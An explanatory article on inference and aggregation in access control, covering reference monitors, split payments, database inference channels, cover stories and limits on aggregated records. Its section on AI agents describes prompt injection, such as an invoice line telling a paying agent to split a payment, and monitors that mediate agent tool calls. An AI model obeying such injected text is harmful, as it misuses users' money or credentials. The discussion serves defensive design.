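# Inference and aggregation: how individually permitted accesses combine into forbidden outcomes

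## Checking each access, and what the check leaves out

Access control is the part of computer security that decides who may do what. When a user or program asks to open a file, run a query or move money, software checks the request against a set of rules and allows or refuses it. Inference and aggregation are names for a failure that this checking does not catch, in which each request is correctly approved but the approved requests together cause something the rules are meant to prevent. Database researchers began studying the problem in the 1970s, and it has come up again with AI systems that carry out long chains of operations on someone's behalf.

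Suppose a company wants a manager to approve any payment above 10,000 dollars, and its payment software applies the rule by checking the amount on each payment order. An employee who has to pay a supplier 18,000 dollars for one machine enters two orders for 9,000 each. The software lets both through because each is below the limit, and the supplier receives the full 18,000 without any manager having seen the purchase.

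The software compared two numbers twice and got the right answer both times, but the company cared about purchases and had written a rule about payment orders. Writers on security separate policy, which states which behaviour or outcomes are acceptable, from mechanism, which enforces the policy. *Access Control Policy and Implementation Guides*, a page from the US standards agency NIST, describes a mechanism as something that translates a user's request, often in terms of a structure that the system provides, such as an access control list, which records who may use a given file. The payment software had a structure for orders and none for purchases, so it could enforce only part of the company's policy.

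*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) represents an execution, meaning one complete run of a system, as a sequence of steps, and defines a policy mathematically as a yes-or-no test on sets of executions. A system satisfies the policy if the set of all its possible executions passes the test. The company's policy rules out any execution that pays more than 10,000 for one purchase without approval, while the software rejects only those in which a single unapproved order exceeds 10,000. The software therefore allows every execution that the company's policy allows, but also the one with two orders of 9,000, which the policy forbids.

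### The reference monitor

The classic design for an access control mechanism comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and could not assume that all of them were honest. The study recommended building on the reference monitor, a component through which every access must pass. The monitor's rules can be pictured as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each file, program or device. Each cell lists the permitted operations, such as reading or writing. When a program tries to read a file, the monitor looks up the cell and allows the read only if reading is listed there.

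Anderson set three conditions for a working monitor. It must be tamperproof, the system must invoke it on every access, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely. The HIS 635, a computer of the period, did not meet them when running the GCOS III operating system. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But when a program needed input or output, the operating system took over on its behalf, and most of the operating system ran with the confinement switched off. The operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because it and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely.

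Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, use the term complete mediation for the rule that a system must check every access to every object, and regard it as the main support of a protection system. To follow the rule, the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and it has to keep checking during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Designers should also be sceptical of storing the result of a check for later use, because someone may have changed the permissions in the meantime.

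Complete mediation requires the system to check every access, but it doesn't specify what the check must take into account. The company's payment software satisfies it by comparing every order with 10,000. Saltzer and Schroeder acknowledge a related limit in their own approach. They concentrate on direct access to stored data and set aside what a user might work out from averages or indexes without reading the data. They call this emphasis perhaps the chief defect of their approach, since they see no reason in principle to distinguish direct from indirect access.

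Much of the early research concerned multilevel systems, which Anderson defines as single systems shared by people with no clearance and people cleared for Confidential, Secret or Top Secret material. The literature usually reduces the levels to two: high information, which a given user may not see, and low information, which that user may see. A Secret report is therefore low for an officer with Top Secret clearance and high for a clerk cleared only for Confidential material. A reference monitor can compare the clerk's clearance with the report's classification and deny access, but it cannot control what the clerk infers from the documents he may open.

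### Three forms of the problem

In the inference problem, a user deduces information he may not read from information he may read. Suppose a personnel database hides who holds a certain clearance, but any employee may read the visitor log for building 5 and the rule that only holders of that clearance can enter the building. An employee who finds a colleague's name in the log can deduce that the colleague holds the clearance. Researchers call such a route an inference channel.

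In the aggregation problem, a collection of items is more sensitive than any item in it. Saltzer and Schroeder describe an airline whose reservation agents may make and cancel bookings for passengers they can name, but may not print a flight's passenger list, because the airline wants management to review any police request for it. An agent who tried enough names could rebuild a good part of the list. This is an example of cardinal aggregation, in which the sensitivity comes from the number of items of one kind.

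The remaining form is a harmful sequence of harmless actions, such as the split payment. Schneider's example is a policy that forbids a program to send messages once it has read a file. Reading and sending are each harmless on their own, but a message sent after the file is read may contain what the program read.

Nobody bypasses the check in any of these cases. In *NCSC Technical Report* 005, written for the US National Computer Security Center, Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues (1996) trace inference and aggregation to the nature of the information and the meaning of the application, with no penetration of any security mechanism. They distinguish inference from a covert channel, a hidden signalling path out of the high level, because the data behind an inference are all low already and nobody at the high level has to send a signal.

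### What the check has to go on

Schneider remarks that the practicality of a security policy depends on whether a mechanism can enforce it, and at what cost. For policies about combinations of accesses, this raises the question of which ones a system can enforce with per-access checks, which allow or refuse each operation when it is requested. The answer depends on what information the check may use, and researchers use the term "reference monitor" for checks that use very different amounts of information.

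The most limited check is memoryless: it uses only the request and a fixed set of permissions. Suppose that, under the payment policy, such a check allows an unapproved order of some amount *a*, and that an employee can submit the same order again. The check allows it every time, so after ⌊10,000/*a*⌋ + 1 orders (10,000 divided by *a*, rounded down, plus one) the total is above 10,000. With *a* = 9,000 that takes two orders, and with *a* = 100 it takes 101. Lowering the limit therefore only increases the number of orders needed. The only memoryless rule that keeps unapproved spending within 10,000 is to refuse every unapproved payment.

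Such a rule is an over-approximation, meaning it is stricter than the policy, so it blocks every violation but also some harmless behaviour. Schneider points out that tightening a rule this way never lets a violation through, and that the strictest such rule forbids the system from doing anything.

A richer check also uses the present state of the system, such as the balance of an account, the time of day or the current list of permissions. This helps only when the present state happens to reflect the relevant part of the past. Suppose the company puts 10,000 into a separate account that only a manager can refill. After one payment of 9,000 the account holds 1,000, so the next order of 9,000 fails even though nobody has kept a log of payments. In an ordinary account holding 50,000, the same check allows the second order, because 41,000 remains after the first.

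Changes in state can also undermine a check. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether there is any way a user named O'Hara could get access to file X. If his name isn't on the file's list of users, he can't open it now, but he may be able to edit the list, or to edit the rule about who can edit it. Each change may be permitted, and a few in a row can end with O'Hara reading the file.

Finally, a check is stateful if it consults a record of earlier accesses. (A check on present state also counts as stateful when the state contains such a record, as the separate account does.) The Chinese Wall policy, a rule against conflicts of interest, needs such a record. In an example for students in UT Austin's *The Chinese Wall Policy*, someone who has opened a file from General Motors can no longer open files from Ford or Chrysler, but can still open files from companies outside that group of competitors.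 The same request can therefore be allowed one day and refused the next, solely because of what he read in between. Schneider models such checks as security automata, machines that keep a summary of the past and reject any step that the summary rules out.

For the payments, a running total is enough. US rules on reporting cash transactions include a similar rule. eCFR's *Aggregation* reproduces the provision, which requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and total more than 10,000 dollars in one business day. The history is of little use unless somebody holds it in one place, and the provision counts all of a bank's domestic branches as one institution. *Currency Transaction Reporting Aggregation*, from FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that administers the reports, concerns a customer who hands cash on one day to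 two outlets acting for the same money-transfer business. Only the business knows about both payments.

A complete record of payments may not show whether a buyer broke the rules. The US Army's rules for government purchase cards, under the heading *Split Purchases*, forbid a cardholder to break up a known requirement to stay within a limit. In their example of a lawful case, a buyer receives a request for $6,000 worth of goods on Monday and orders them, then receives another request from the same customer on Wednesday and orders $5,000 worth from the same vendor. The orders are lawful because the buyer did not know of the second request when he placed the first order. Had he known, the same two orders could have been a violation. A check of the week's total against a $10,000 limit would refuse Wednesday's order in both situations, and a check of each order alone would allow it in both. Payment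 records can't distinguish the two situations because they don't show what the buyer knew on Monday.

### Agents and tool calls

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by requesting operations from outside software and reading the results. Each request is a tool call. An agent told to pay the month's bills might call a mail tool to fetch the invoices, read them, and then call a payment tool for each one. The model only produces the requests and ordinary software carries them out, so the natural place for a reference monitor is between the two.

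The results come back as text, which the model reads in much the same way as it reads its user's instructions. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in data that the agent will read, and the agent may follow them. For example, an invoice could contain a line telling the reader to pay in two halves. The survey *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (2026) warns that an attacker can use prompt injection to make an agent reveal or misuse the credentials it holds, such as the keys to a digital wallet.

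Designers of agent systems have gone back to ideas from the 1970s. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a monitor that intercepts an agent's system calls, the requests that programs make to the core of the operating system, and decides on each before it takes effect. The monitor relies partly on a language model, which judges whether a request is necessary and safe for the task. It also stores its decisions and reuses them when the same request recurs during the run. Saltzer and Schroeder urged scepticism about this shortcut, and it would be a mistake for a policy on totals, because a stored approval for 9,000 would also cover the next 9,000.

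Mediating every access is also harder when the agent can act in several ways. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes an agent that directly deletes or sends messages in a mailbox while a tool is reading it. The paper proposes isolating the agent, so that its own processes are paused while the tool runs and it can affect anything only through the monitor.

Other designs let the monitor use more than the request. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), the monitor combines the type of action and its arguments with facts about the session so far, and passes them to a policy engine that determines whether to block the action. Some of these facts are labels on data, which carry over to anything the agent makes from that data. In the paper's example, the agent tries to send an email with two such labels outside the organisation, and the policy denies any external email that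 has both.

Agent payments raise almost the same problem as the company's. *SoK: Blockchain Agent-to-Agent Payments* (2026), another survey, finds that authorisation rules on single transactions, such as limits on amount or recipient, miss the history of the run and the cumulative spending. An agent under an attacker's influence can keep making payments that satisfy all of those rules. According to *ActWithin* (2026), a study of wrong payments in batches delegated to agents, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) already lets users approve a cumulative budget and a maximum number of recurring payments in advance. Under a single budget of 10,000, the second payment of 9,000 should fail. Someone still has to decide what counts against the budget, because AP2 tracks approvals and their presentation for payment, whereas *ActWithin* counts only settled payments.

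## Inferring a protected fact from permitted ones

An army office lets all its staff look up each other's ranks and the salary for each rank, but keeps secret what any named person earns. The two tables below are therefore classified low, and any table that pairs names with salaries is classified high.

| Name | Rank |
|---|---|
| Ames | captain |
| Brandt | major |
| Costa | captain |

| Rank | Salary |
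|---|---|
| captain | 80,000 |
| major | 95,000 |

A clerk who reads both tables finds that Ames is a captain and that captains earn 80,000, so he knows what Ames earns. He can do the same for Brandt and Costa. The standard database operation for this is the join, which matches the rows of two tables on a shared column. Joining these two tables on rank produces the whole high table. The reference monitor checked both reads against the clerk's permissions and correctly allowed each one.

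The clerk can be certain of the result because all captains earn the same salary. Database theory calls this a functional dependency. A column X determines a column Y, written X → Y, if any two rows with the same value of X also have the same value of Y. In this office, Name → Rank and Rank → Salary both hold, so two rows with the same name must have the same rank and therefore the same salary. Name → Salary therefore holds too. If some captains earned 84,000, Rank → Salary would fail, and the clerk could only narrow Ames's salary down to two figures.

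Yip (1998), in *A Data Level Database Inference Detection System*, works through an example of the same form with job titles in place of ranks. He points out that the problem does not depend on secrecy levels. A system without them might refuse any query that asks for names and salaries together, but the user could still make the two lookups separately.

### Deductive, abductive and probabilistic channels

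The clerk needed only the two tables and the rule that each rank has one salary. Other inferences depend on something the user already knew, or produce only a good guess. Garvey, Lunt and Stickel classify inference channels by how firmly the protected fact follows from the permitted data, in a 1991 workshop paper that Burns (1993) included in *Research Directions in Database Security IV*.

In a deductive channel, also called a logical channel, the high fact can be formally proved from low data alone. The rank example is one, as long as the rule about salaries counts as low data. If all the data and rules can be expressed in propositional logic, which deals in fixed statements that are true or false, a program can always determine whether such a proof exists, though it may take very long. Rules about everything of a kind, such as "every officer in building 5 holds a clearance", need first-order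 logic. No program can determine whether a proof exists in every first-order case, so an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that the database is safe.

In an abductive channel, the proof has a gap that the user can fill with a plausible assumption. Garvey, Lunt and Stickel give the example of a database with three tables. One low table lists employee numbers, names and addresses, another low table lists salaries under a different set of numbers, and a secret table links the two sets. The design is sound until somebody adds each employee's start date to the salary table. Start dates are not secret, and colleagues tend to know them. Someone who remembers when Ames joined and finds only one salary with that date learns what Ames earns.

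One proposed method for finding such gaps uses a theorem prover that works backwards from the high fact. It looks for assumptions *A* which, added to the low data *T*, would prove the high fact *Q*. In the example, it assumes that the user knows Ames's name and start date and that few employees share either. Each assumption and proof step has a weight, which can be lower for facts a user is more likely to know. A proof with a low total weight suggests a dangerous channel, and a security officer then judges whether its assumptions are realistic.

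In a probabilistic channel, low data make the high fact more likely than the policy allows, without proving it. Suppose a flight's destination is high, while the aircraft's range, payload and departure airfield are low. A user can rule out every airport beyond the aircraft's range and every airport that can't handle that type of aircraft.

Dorothy Denning and Matthew Morgenstern proposed a way to score such partial inferences, which Ashby and colleagues describe. Let H(y) be the uncertainty about a high item y, and Hₓ(y) the uncertainty that remains once the user knows x. The score is the share of the uncertainty that x removes:

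INFER(x → y) = (H(y) − Hₓ(y)) / H(y)

With *n* equally likely possibilities, the uncertainty is log₂ *n*. If the low data cut 32 possible airports to 4, the uncertainty falls from 5 to 2 and the score is 0.6. A score of 0 means that x reveals nothing about y, and 1 means that x determines y. Denning and Morgenstern themselves saw two serious drawbacks. Hₓ(y) is hard or impossible to determine in practice, and the score doesn't reflect how much work an inference takes. An encrypted message would usually score 1 because trying every key would reveal the text, even though nobody has time to try them all.

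### What the user already knows

A user can draw inferences from a database's schema, meaning the names and arrangement of its tables and columns, as well as from the values in the tables. In a model company that Ashby and colleagues use as their running example, the existence of a column for the target platform of research projects is itself classified high, because it shows that projects have such targets.

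Constraints, the rules that stored values must obey, can also reveal protected facts. Sushil Jajodia, in Burns's volume, gives the case of a number A with a low classification and a secret number B, whose sum must stay below 20. A user who knows the rule and reads that A is 15 learns that B is below 5. Missing data can attract attention too. An aircraft whose cargo field is blank is more interesting than one listed as carrying food, and a row that disappears may have moved to a higher classification level. Users also have knowledge from outside the database, such as familiarity with the organisation, specialist training and common sense.

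Denning stated the problem in terms of sets. For a given user, the data divide into a visible set, which the user may read, and an invisible set. The known set contains everything the user knows, whether from queries or elsewhere. An inference problem exists when the known set overlaps the invisible set. The system can list the invisible data but not everything the user knows.

Denning and many researchers after her therefore adopt the closed-world assumption, under which the database contains both the information a user reasons from and the information he infers. This makes the search for channels finite and orderly, and it is harmless in the rank example, where both tables are stored. The assumption fails for the start date, because the database doesn't record that a colleague remembers the day Ames arrived. Ashby and colleagues believe no general solution is possible, since nobody can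 account for outside knowledge and human reasoning.

Donald Marks found a partial solution, which the same report describes. Suppose that the low data show who parks in lot C and the high data show who holds a clearance. Instead of guessing every route a user might take from one to the other, the designer can check whether everyone who parks in lot C holds a clearance. If anyone there lacks one, no valid chain of reasoning, inside or outside the database, leads from lot C to a clearance with certainty. If everyone there has one, a chain may exist or the match may be a coincidence, and the designer has to choose between leaving a possible channel open and hiding harmless parking data. The check works only if the database contains both the parking and the clearance data. It also doesn't rule out inferences that are merely probable. If 49 of the 50 people who park in lot C hold clearances, a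 user can still guess with high confidence that a particular one does.

### Relabelling the data

The simplest control is to raise the label of data that the inference needs. In the army office, the designer could label the salary column of the pay table high. The clerk would still learn that Ames is a captain, but not what captains earn.

Hiding the pay table also restricts users who would never have inferred anyone's salary. As Yip observes of his own example, the policy does not forbid users to know what a job pays, and someone who reads only the pay table can't work out any individual's salary. Hiding the ranks instead would keep the pay scale open but stop staff from looking up who is a major. A memoryless check has no record of whether the clerk has already read the other table, so it must close one of the two to every low user. This over-approximates the policy, which forbids only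 the combination.

Choosing what to hide gets harder as dependencies multiply. Ashby and colleagues cite a result by Su on dependencies that users know, whether or not the database declares them. Labelling the data so that these dependencies leak nothing, while keeping as much as possible available to low users, is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. Raising one label can also open a new channel. Once the pay scale is labelled high, a low document that mentions a captain's pay becomes a leak. Some data can't be raised because they are already public or the law requires their publication.

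For a constraint such as A + B < 20, the designer can also choose between raising A's classification, which takes A away from low users, and making the rule itself secret. If the rule is secret, low users keep A, but the system no longer checks their entries against the rule, so they may enter values that break it.

Moving a column is sometimes enough to stop a leak. Garvey, Lunt and Stickel repair the start-date leak by putting the date in the table of names, where it reveals nothing about pay. Low users can no longer compare salaries by length of service, but they can still read every separate item. In a working database, such a redesign can mean changing existing programs and storing some data twice, and Yip notes that the copies may then become inconsistent.

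In the extreme, relabelling would classify all data as high and clear every user to read it, which removes the inference problem only by giving people access to things they should not see. In practice, organisations accept some leakage. Jajodia describes a case in which an aircraft's destination is secret but the fuel needed for each destination is not, so the fuel loaded hints at where the aircraft is going. The hint is weak because many destinations need the same amount, and clearing the whole fuelling crew to the Secret level would be a great deal of trouble. His solution is for a trusted user to list aircraft and their fuel loads, release the list at a lower level, and update it from time to time.

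### Searching the schema for a second path

Relabelling works only if somebody has noticed the channel, and in a database with hundreds of tables the designer may miss it. Several tools therefore search the schema for channels. They represent each column as a point and each functional dependency as a line between two points, then look for pairs of columns joined by more than one path. Each path gets the secrecy level of its most secret link. In the army office, the direct link from name to salary is high, but every link in the path through rank is low, so the tools report a channel.

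DISSECT, a prototype from the research institute SRI International, does this for links between tables. It can also propose which columns to raise, using weights that the designer assigns to losing each one. But the designer has to decide whether two paths mean the same thing. A high path might link an employee to his home telephone number, while a low path links him through his office to the office number. Both end in a telephone number, but they mean different things, and closing the low path would hide a harmless directory. Merlin, a prototype from the University of Alabama in Huntsville, finds second paths from functional dependencies, but Ashby and colleagues report that it missed real inferences.

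Some of those misses are inevitable because a schema doesn't record every regularity in the data. UC Davis' *Inference Detection in Database Systems*, a project description, gives the example of a firm where job title does not determine salary, since two vice-presidents may earn different amounts. Title may still determine salary for every job lower down. A tool that reads the schema finds no dependency and reports no channel, but a user can still work out the salaries of lower-ranking staff from their job titles.

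The opposite error is equally inherent, because a schema search flags a path if a user could follow it, whether or not anyone does. If the designer responds by raising a label, all low users lose access to the data, including those who would only have read one end of the path.

### Rewriting or refusing queries

To avoid that loss, the system can wait to check for inferences until a user submits a query. In *Security checking in relational database management systems augmented with inference engines* (1987), Thuraisingham proposed adding an inference engine, a program that draws conclusions from stored facts and rules, to a multilevel database. She later worked on the idea at the research organisation MITRE, where a prototype put a constraint processor between the user and the database. The processor holds security constraints, such as "names and salaries together are high", and changes a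 query or its answer to fit them, taking into account the rows the user has already fetched and outside knowledge entered as rules.

In the army office, a clerk who asks for names with salaries would get only the names. If he then asks for names with ranks, the processor can allow the request and record it. If he next asks for the pay scale, the processor withholds the salaries, because under the stored rule that rank determines salary, he could use them to work out who earns what. A colleague who asked for the pay scale first could read it, but would then be refused the ranks. The control withholds data only from people who have already seen the other half. Some of them will be innocent, but it withholds far less than closing one table to everyone.

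The control can't act on outside knowledge that nobody has written into its rules. At the workshop Burns documented, Teresa Lunt remarked that checking a rule base against the real-world policy is also hard. Refusals can reveal protected information too. The participants discussed a system that would reject data entered at the wrong level or move it to a higher one. By watching which entries the system rejected and which disappeared, users with low clearance could work out a rule such as "all flights to Baghdad are top secret", which may itself be secret.

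A query can also leak secret data through its condition, even when its answer contains only low data. In Jajodia's example, a low table lists employees and their projects, and a secret table lists projects and their types. A low user asks for the names of employees whose project appears in the secret table. Each returned name is low, but together the names reveal which projects the secret table covers. The database can easily prevent this leak by evaluating each query using only data that the user may read, which denies low users nothing they are entitled to.

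Processing rules at every query takes time, so MITRE moved part of the work to when data enter the database. In a 1991 patent application, Thuraisingham, Ford and colleagues describe a system that applies its constraints at query time, at update time and during design.

### Storing a different row for each level

A different kind of leak comes from the rule that each row in a table must have a unique key. Suppose a hidden row lists flight 204 as carrying weapons, and a user without clearance to see it tries to add his own row for flight 204. If the database refuses because the number is taken, he learns that a hidden flight exists. Under polyinstantiation, the database accepts his row and keeps both, because it treats the secrecy level as part of the key.

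This protects the secret but leaves the database with two accounts of one flight. The designers of a system for the US Air Force's Military Airlift Command chose to show cleared users only the high row because they thought it was more likely to be right. Uncleared users see only the low row, and may plan their work around it even if it is wrong.

The same mechanism can be used to store a deliberate lie, such as a low row listing flight 204's cargo as food, instead of leaving a gap. *Inference and Cover Stories*, an article from the US National Security Agency's *Cryptologic Quarterly*, describes two ways such cover stories fail. In the first, readers can infer the truth from other low data. For example, a low row lists a reconnaissance flight as a supply mission, but other low tables connect the flight to its pilot, the pilot to his organisation and the organisation to its type of mission.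 The designer would need to add a second cover story somewhere in that chain or change the design.

In the second failure, the cover story itself lets uncleared users infer the hidden fact. An organisation's specialty, Russian language, is confidential, so uncleared users see a row that lists it as "language". The row includes the organisation's real telephone number to stay plausible and useful. The low phone book shows which employees have that number, and a low table of education shows what they studied. The article gives a formal test for this fault, which checks whether each true item in the row can be linked back to the hidden fact through data at a lower classification level than that fact. Here the test identifies the telephone number, and the remedy is to falsify that too, which leaves an uncleared person who needs to call the organisation with the wrong number.

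A database that passes the test may still be unsafe, because the test establishes only that a cover story can't be used to expose what it covers. The low data may contain other kinds of channels, and an uncleared user may know enough about the world to see that the story is implausible.

### Detecting inferences in the data themselves

The prototype that Raymond Yip built at UC Davis examines the rows that queries return, so it can use regularities that never appear in the schema. Yip and Levitt's *The Design and Implementation of a Data Level Database Inference Detection System* lists six rules for comparing one user's queries. One rule applies when, for example, a user asks for the salaries, without names, of everybody hired before 2010, and every figure is 70,000. If the user then asks for the names of lieutenants hired before 2000, those people must all be in the first group, so each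 of them earns 70,000. A schema search would not find this channel, which involves no functional dependency.

When a rule applies, the system adds the inferred result to the user's stored queries and tries the rules again, so it can detect inferences that take several steps. Yip proves that the rules are sound, meaning that they do not flag legitimate queries. A user who reads only the pay scale therefore keeps access to it, which avoids the main drawback of relabelling.

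Yip and Levitt timed their system, about 4,000 lines of Perl, on a 1990s workstation with randomly generated tables and queries. With 500 queries returning 50 rows each, the average time per query stayed between roughly 1.8 and 2.5 seconds as the table grew from 1,000 to 10,000 rows. Larger answers slowed the system, since more rows overlapped and more inferences became possible. It also slowed as the number of queries rose from 200 to 1,200, because it compares each new query with the earlier ones. They conclude that the approach could be practical when users retrieve little relative to the size of the database, and that a user who retrieves a lot of overlapping data is suspicious anyway.

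Chen (2005), in *The inference problem in multilevel secure databases*, finds the same trade-off across the field: removing inference channels during design often over-classifies data, while detecting them in the data itself keeps more of it available but requires a lot of computation.

In these tests, Yip and Levitt recorded the time per query and how often the rules applied. The queries were random and included no real attacks, so the results do not show what share of actual inference attempts the system would catch. The UC Davis project description does not claim that the system detects everything, since the general problem is NP-complete. The project aims to make an attacker issue more queries, which other software might then notice as unusual. Yip found that users could infer more when their answers overlapped more and when they had read a larger fraction of the database, so both could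 serve as warning signs.

The rules also assume that the data do not change and that one person issues all the queries. An operator who suspects two users of cooperating can run the detector on their combined queries, but the detector cannot account for outside knowledge. A colleague who remembers when Ames joined needs only one query, for the salary with that start date, and the system has no earlier query to compare it with.

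## Collections more sensitive than their parts

In the aggregation problem, gathering the open items is itself the violation, so the user has nothing to deduce, unlike the clerk in the army office, who deduced a secret from two open tables. Dorothy Denning divided aggregation problems into cardinal aggregation, as with the airline's passenger list, and data association, in which the link between items of different kinds is sensitive. Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues report that designers can control data association with ordinary labelled tables, but that effective mechanisms for cardinal aggregation were still a research problem in 1996.

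### Labelling the link

Suppose a company does secret work for a government agency. Anyone may know that the company and the agency exist, but the government classifies their relationship. A database designer would normally record the relationship by adding the agency's number to the company's row, where every reader of the row would see it. To protect the relationship, the designer can use the three-table design from Garvey, Lunt and Stickel's salary example, with open tables of companies and agencies and a high table that pairs company numbers with agency numbers.

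A low user can read both open tables in full but has no column on which to join them. A cleared user can join all three tables, and the system automatically gives the result the label of the contract table, the highest among the data he read. The designer doesn't have to hide any company or agency. A memoryless check is enough because the sensitive combination is now stored as a table with its own label, which the check can compare with the user's clearance.

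The method works only if the designer knows that the link is the secret. Lunt (1990), in *Research Directions in Database Security, II*, notes that nobody would classify the number 17.3 by itself, but it may be secret as the yield of a particular weapon. If an employee's skills are secret and his name is not, the secret may be the skills themselves or only the fact that he has them. Gary Smith of George Mason University pointed out that most database systems then under development could not represent this distinction.

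The open tables must also contain nothing that restores the link, as the start date did in the salary example. Row order can restore it too. If a table of names and a table of salaries list the staff in the same order, the third salary belongs to the third name. The volume Burns edited includes a paper by Al-Eifan and Lin on using entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to randomise the order of items in a collection.

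Some sensitive combinations have more than two members. Lin's method, which Ashby and colleagues describe, starts from a list of forbidden combinations, such as {A, B, C}, {A, C, F}, {D, F, Y, Z} and {E, F, G, H}. If the owner raises A and F to high, low users cannot complete any of the four, since each contains A or F, and the other eight items stay open. Raising C and F works equally well. The owner could also keep only A and F open and raise the other eight, if low users need those two most. All these choices also block some access that the policy permits.

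### How many entries are too many

Cardinal aggregation has no link to store in a separate table. The usual example is an intelligence agency's telephone book, in which each entry is unclassified but the whole book is classified. Ashby and colleagues ask what the agency wants to protect, which might be the size of each department, the total number of staff, the identity of certain employees, or the agency's special skills.

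How many entries from an agency's staff directory it takes to reveal a secret depends on the secret. If the secret is the size of a department with twelve people, their twelve entries reveal it, even if the directory has thousands. If the secret is that a certain person works for the agency, one entry is enough, and no limit on the number of entries can protect it. A small sample may be enough to estimate the total number of staff. Suppose that each entry shows a staff number and that the agency numbered its current staff from 1 upwards. If the highest number in a random sample of *k* entries is *m*, a standard estimate of the total is *m* + *m*/*k* − 1. For example, if the highest number in a sample of ten is 4,400, the estimate is about 4,840.

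The Army's complete troop list is classified, although information about each organisation on it is unclassified. Ashby and colleagues report that it is difficult to get anyone to say how many entries can be combined before the result becomes sensitive. If the Army wants to hide its capacity to fight, the entries that matter are the combat units, because a reader can add up what they can do from unclassified knowledge about each type of unit. He might learn little from a much longer list of support units. But he might also estimate fighting capacity from the communications units, so a limit on combat units alone might not hide it.

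In the third example, a network operator treats the failure of any one circuit as harmless information but the list of all current failures as sensitive, because the list could reveal where a single further failure would cut the network. Ashby and colleagues reason that an adversary who knows of only one or two failures can't mount an effective attack. Whether that is true depends on the layout of the network. If three circuits connect a base to the rest of the network and two are down, an attacker who sees those two reports knows which circuit to cut, while twenty reports from elsewhere are useless for attacking that base. The sensitivity also changes with time, because a report loses its value to an attacker once engineers repair the circuit.

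Some organisations set a numerical threshold. Vicky Ashby of MITRE, who examined classification guides, found Army systems in which up to five records were unclassified and more than five were secret. A sum or average over more than five records was also secret.

### The dispute over cardinal policies

In *Aggregation and Inference: Facts and Fallacies* (1989), Teresa Lunt argued that many supposed aggregation problems are badly stated inference problems. If she is right, the agency should first identify the fact it wants to hide, such as its total staff, and then look for low-classified data that reveal it. Some participants at the 1991 workshop likewise argued that the secret protected by the five-record rule was whatever a reader could infer from the records.

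Ashby and colleagues partly agree. They argue that an organisation has no aggregation problem when it has only listed the facts it wants to protect. The problem appears when somebody writes a rule that classifies a collection, often to make an inference harder. They therefore describe cardinal aggregation as a form of control against inference, but also as a new vulnerability, because users allowed to read each item may be able to assemble the collection undetected.

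Other researchers go further and consider cardinal policies fundamentally unsound; Ashby and colleagues cite Catherine Meadows of the US Naval Research Laboratory for this view. The policies are hard to defend as a system of labels, because a label normally means that people below a certain clearance may not have the information, but cardinal policies allow those people to have all of it, one piece at a time.

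The defenders reply that the organisation can't work if it classifies the individual items. An agency's staff have to be reachable by telephone, the Army has to deal with its own units and suppliers, and technicians need the failure reports to repair circuits. Ashby and colleagues trace most cardinal policies to this conflict between protecting information and dealing efficiently with outside organisations, which mostly work with unclassified material.

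The reply explains why such policies exist but doesn't make the threshold easier to set. In the model company that Ashby and colleagues use, the protected fact is which critical technologies the company works on. Each employee's degree subject is open, but the full collection is classified because it might reveal those technologies. Knowing this, the designer still can't tell whether the rule should apply to ten employees, ten percent of them or everyone on one project. Lunt's approach would at least direct attention to the employees on sensitive projects, whereas under a simple numerical threshold they count the same as canteen staff.

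### Remedies and how they fail

As with inference, the owner can classify everything at the high level. Users not cleared to that level then lose access to the single items, which the policy meant to leave open. Any item leaving the system needs a review first, usually by hand. Ashby and colleagues consider this approach practical only when little of the data belongs at a lower level.

A variation stores the data at the higher sensitivity level and releases single items on request. A telephone operator does this when she checks that a caller knows an employee's name and workplace, then gives him that employee's number but never the whole directory. She can also notice if the same caller keeps asking for numbers. The method fails when there are too many requests to review.

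The owner can also restrict how much of the data each user can reach. If a collection of 1,000 entries becomes sensitive above 300, the owner can label 700 of them high, which hides most of the data from all low users. The owner could instead split the entries into ten blocks of 100 and give each user access to at most three blocks. But a user who needs an entry from a fourth block can't get it, and the administrator has to revise the arrangement as data and staff change.

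Labelled views protect a collection without hiding particular entries. A view is a stored query whose results a user may see without having access to the underlying tables. Wilson proposed giving a low label to views that return a small part of the collection and a high label to those that return a large part. Users may write their own queries only if a reviewer checks the results, since they could otherwise avoid the labels. The method labels each large result correctly, but it doesn't add up the small ones. Someone who may see five records at a time can collect 60 records in twelve queries. A high label on a view of open data may also draw attention to the collection's sensitivity.

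In auditing, software or a security officer checks the record of past queries for this pattern and raises an alarm when a user has taken unusually many entries. By then the user already has them, and a patient collector can take them slowly enough to look normal.

To prevent the violation, the system has to count what each user has received before it answers the next query. Motro, Marks and Jajodia (1994), in *Aggregation in Relational Databases*, argue that an owner should be able to specify particular secrets within a database and limit how much of each the system discloses. In their method, the owner defines a sensitive collection *C* and a limit *t*. Let *S* be the entries of *C* that the user already has, and *Q* the entries that his new query would return. The system answers only if

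|*S* ∪ (*Q* ∩ *C*)| ≤ *t*

The system counts the different entries of *C* that a user would have after a request, and answers only if that number is within the limit. Suppose the limit is 300 and the user has 250 entries. If he asks for 240, of which he already has 200, he will end up with 290, so the system answers. A method that only added up the sizes of the answers would get 490 and refuse.

The method also handles indirect descriptions of the same collection. If the staff of Building 1 are the sensitive collection and everyone in Division A works there, a query about Division A counts towards the limit. Ashby and colleagues note that the method works only on databases with a single table and queries that select rows by exact values, although Motro and colleagues conjectured that they could extend it.

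This stateful check enforces the numerical limit for each user without closing any entry in advance, so it blocks far fewer harmless requests than the other remedies. It can't prevent colluding users from pooling their shares. Its protection also depends on how well the limit is chosen, and it would count 300 support units the same as 300 combat units.

Aggregation can also be measured by counting the records a person is permitted to see, before they have read any. Ross Anderson's 1996 security policy for the British Medical Association takes this approach to medical records. It addresses the risk that clinicians on the access lists of millions of patients will face bribes or threats from people who trade in information. Its *Aggregation control* principle requires that patients receive special notification if a person about to join their access list can already see the records of many others.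 Patients therefore learn of the concentration even if there is no agreed number at which it becomes a violation.

### Linking separate datasets

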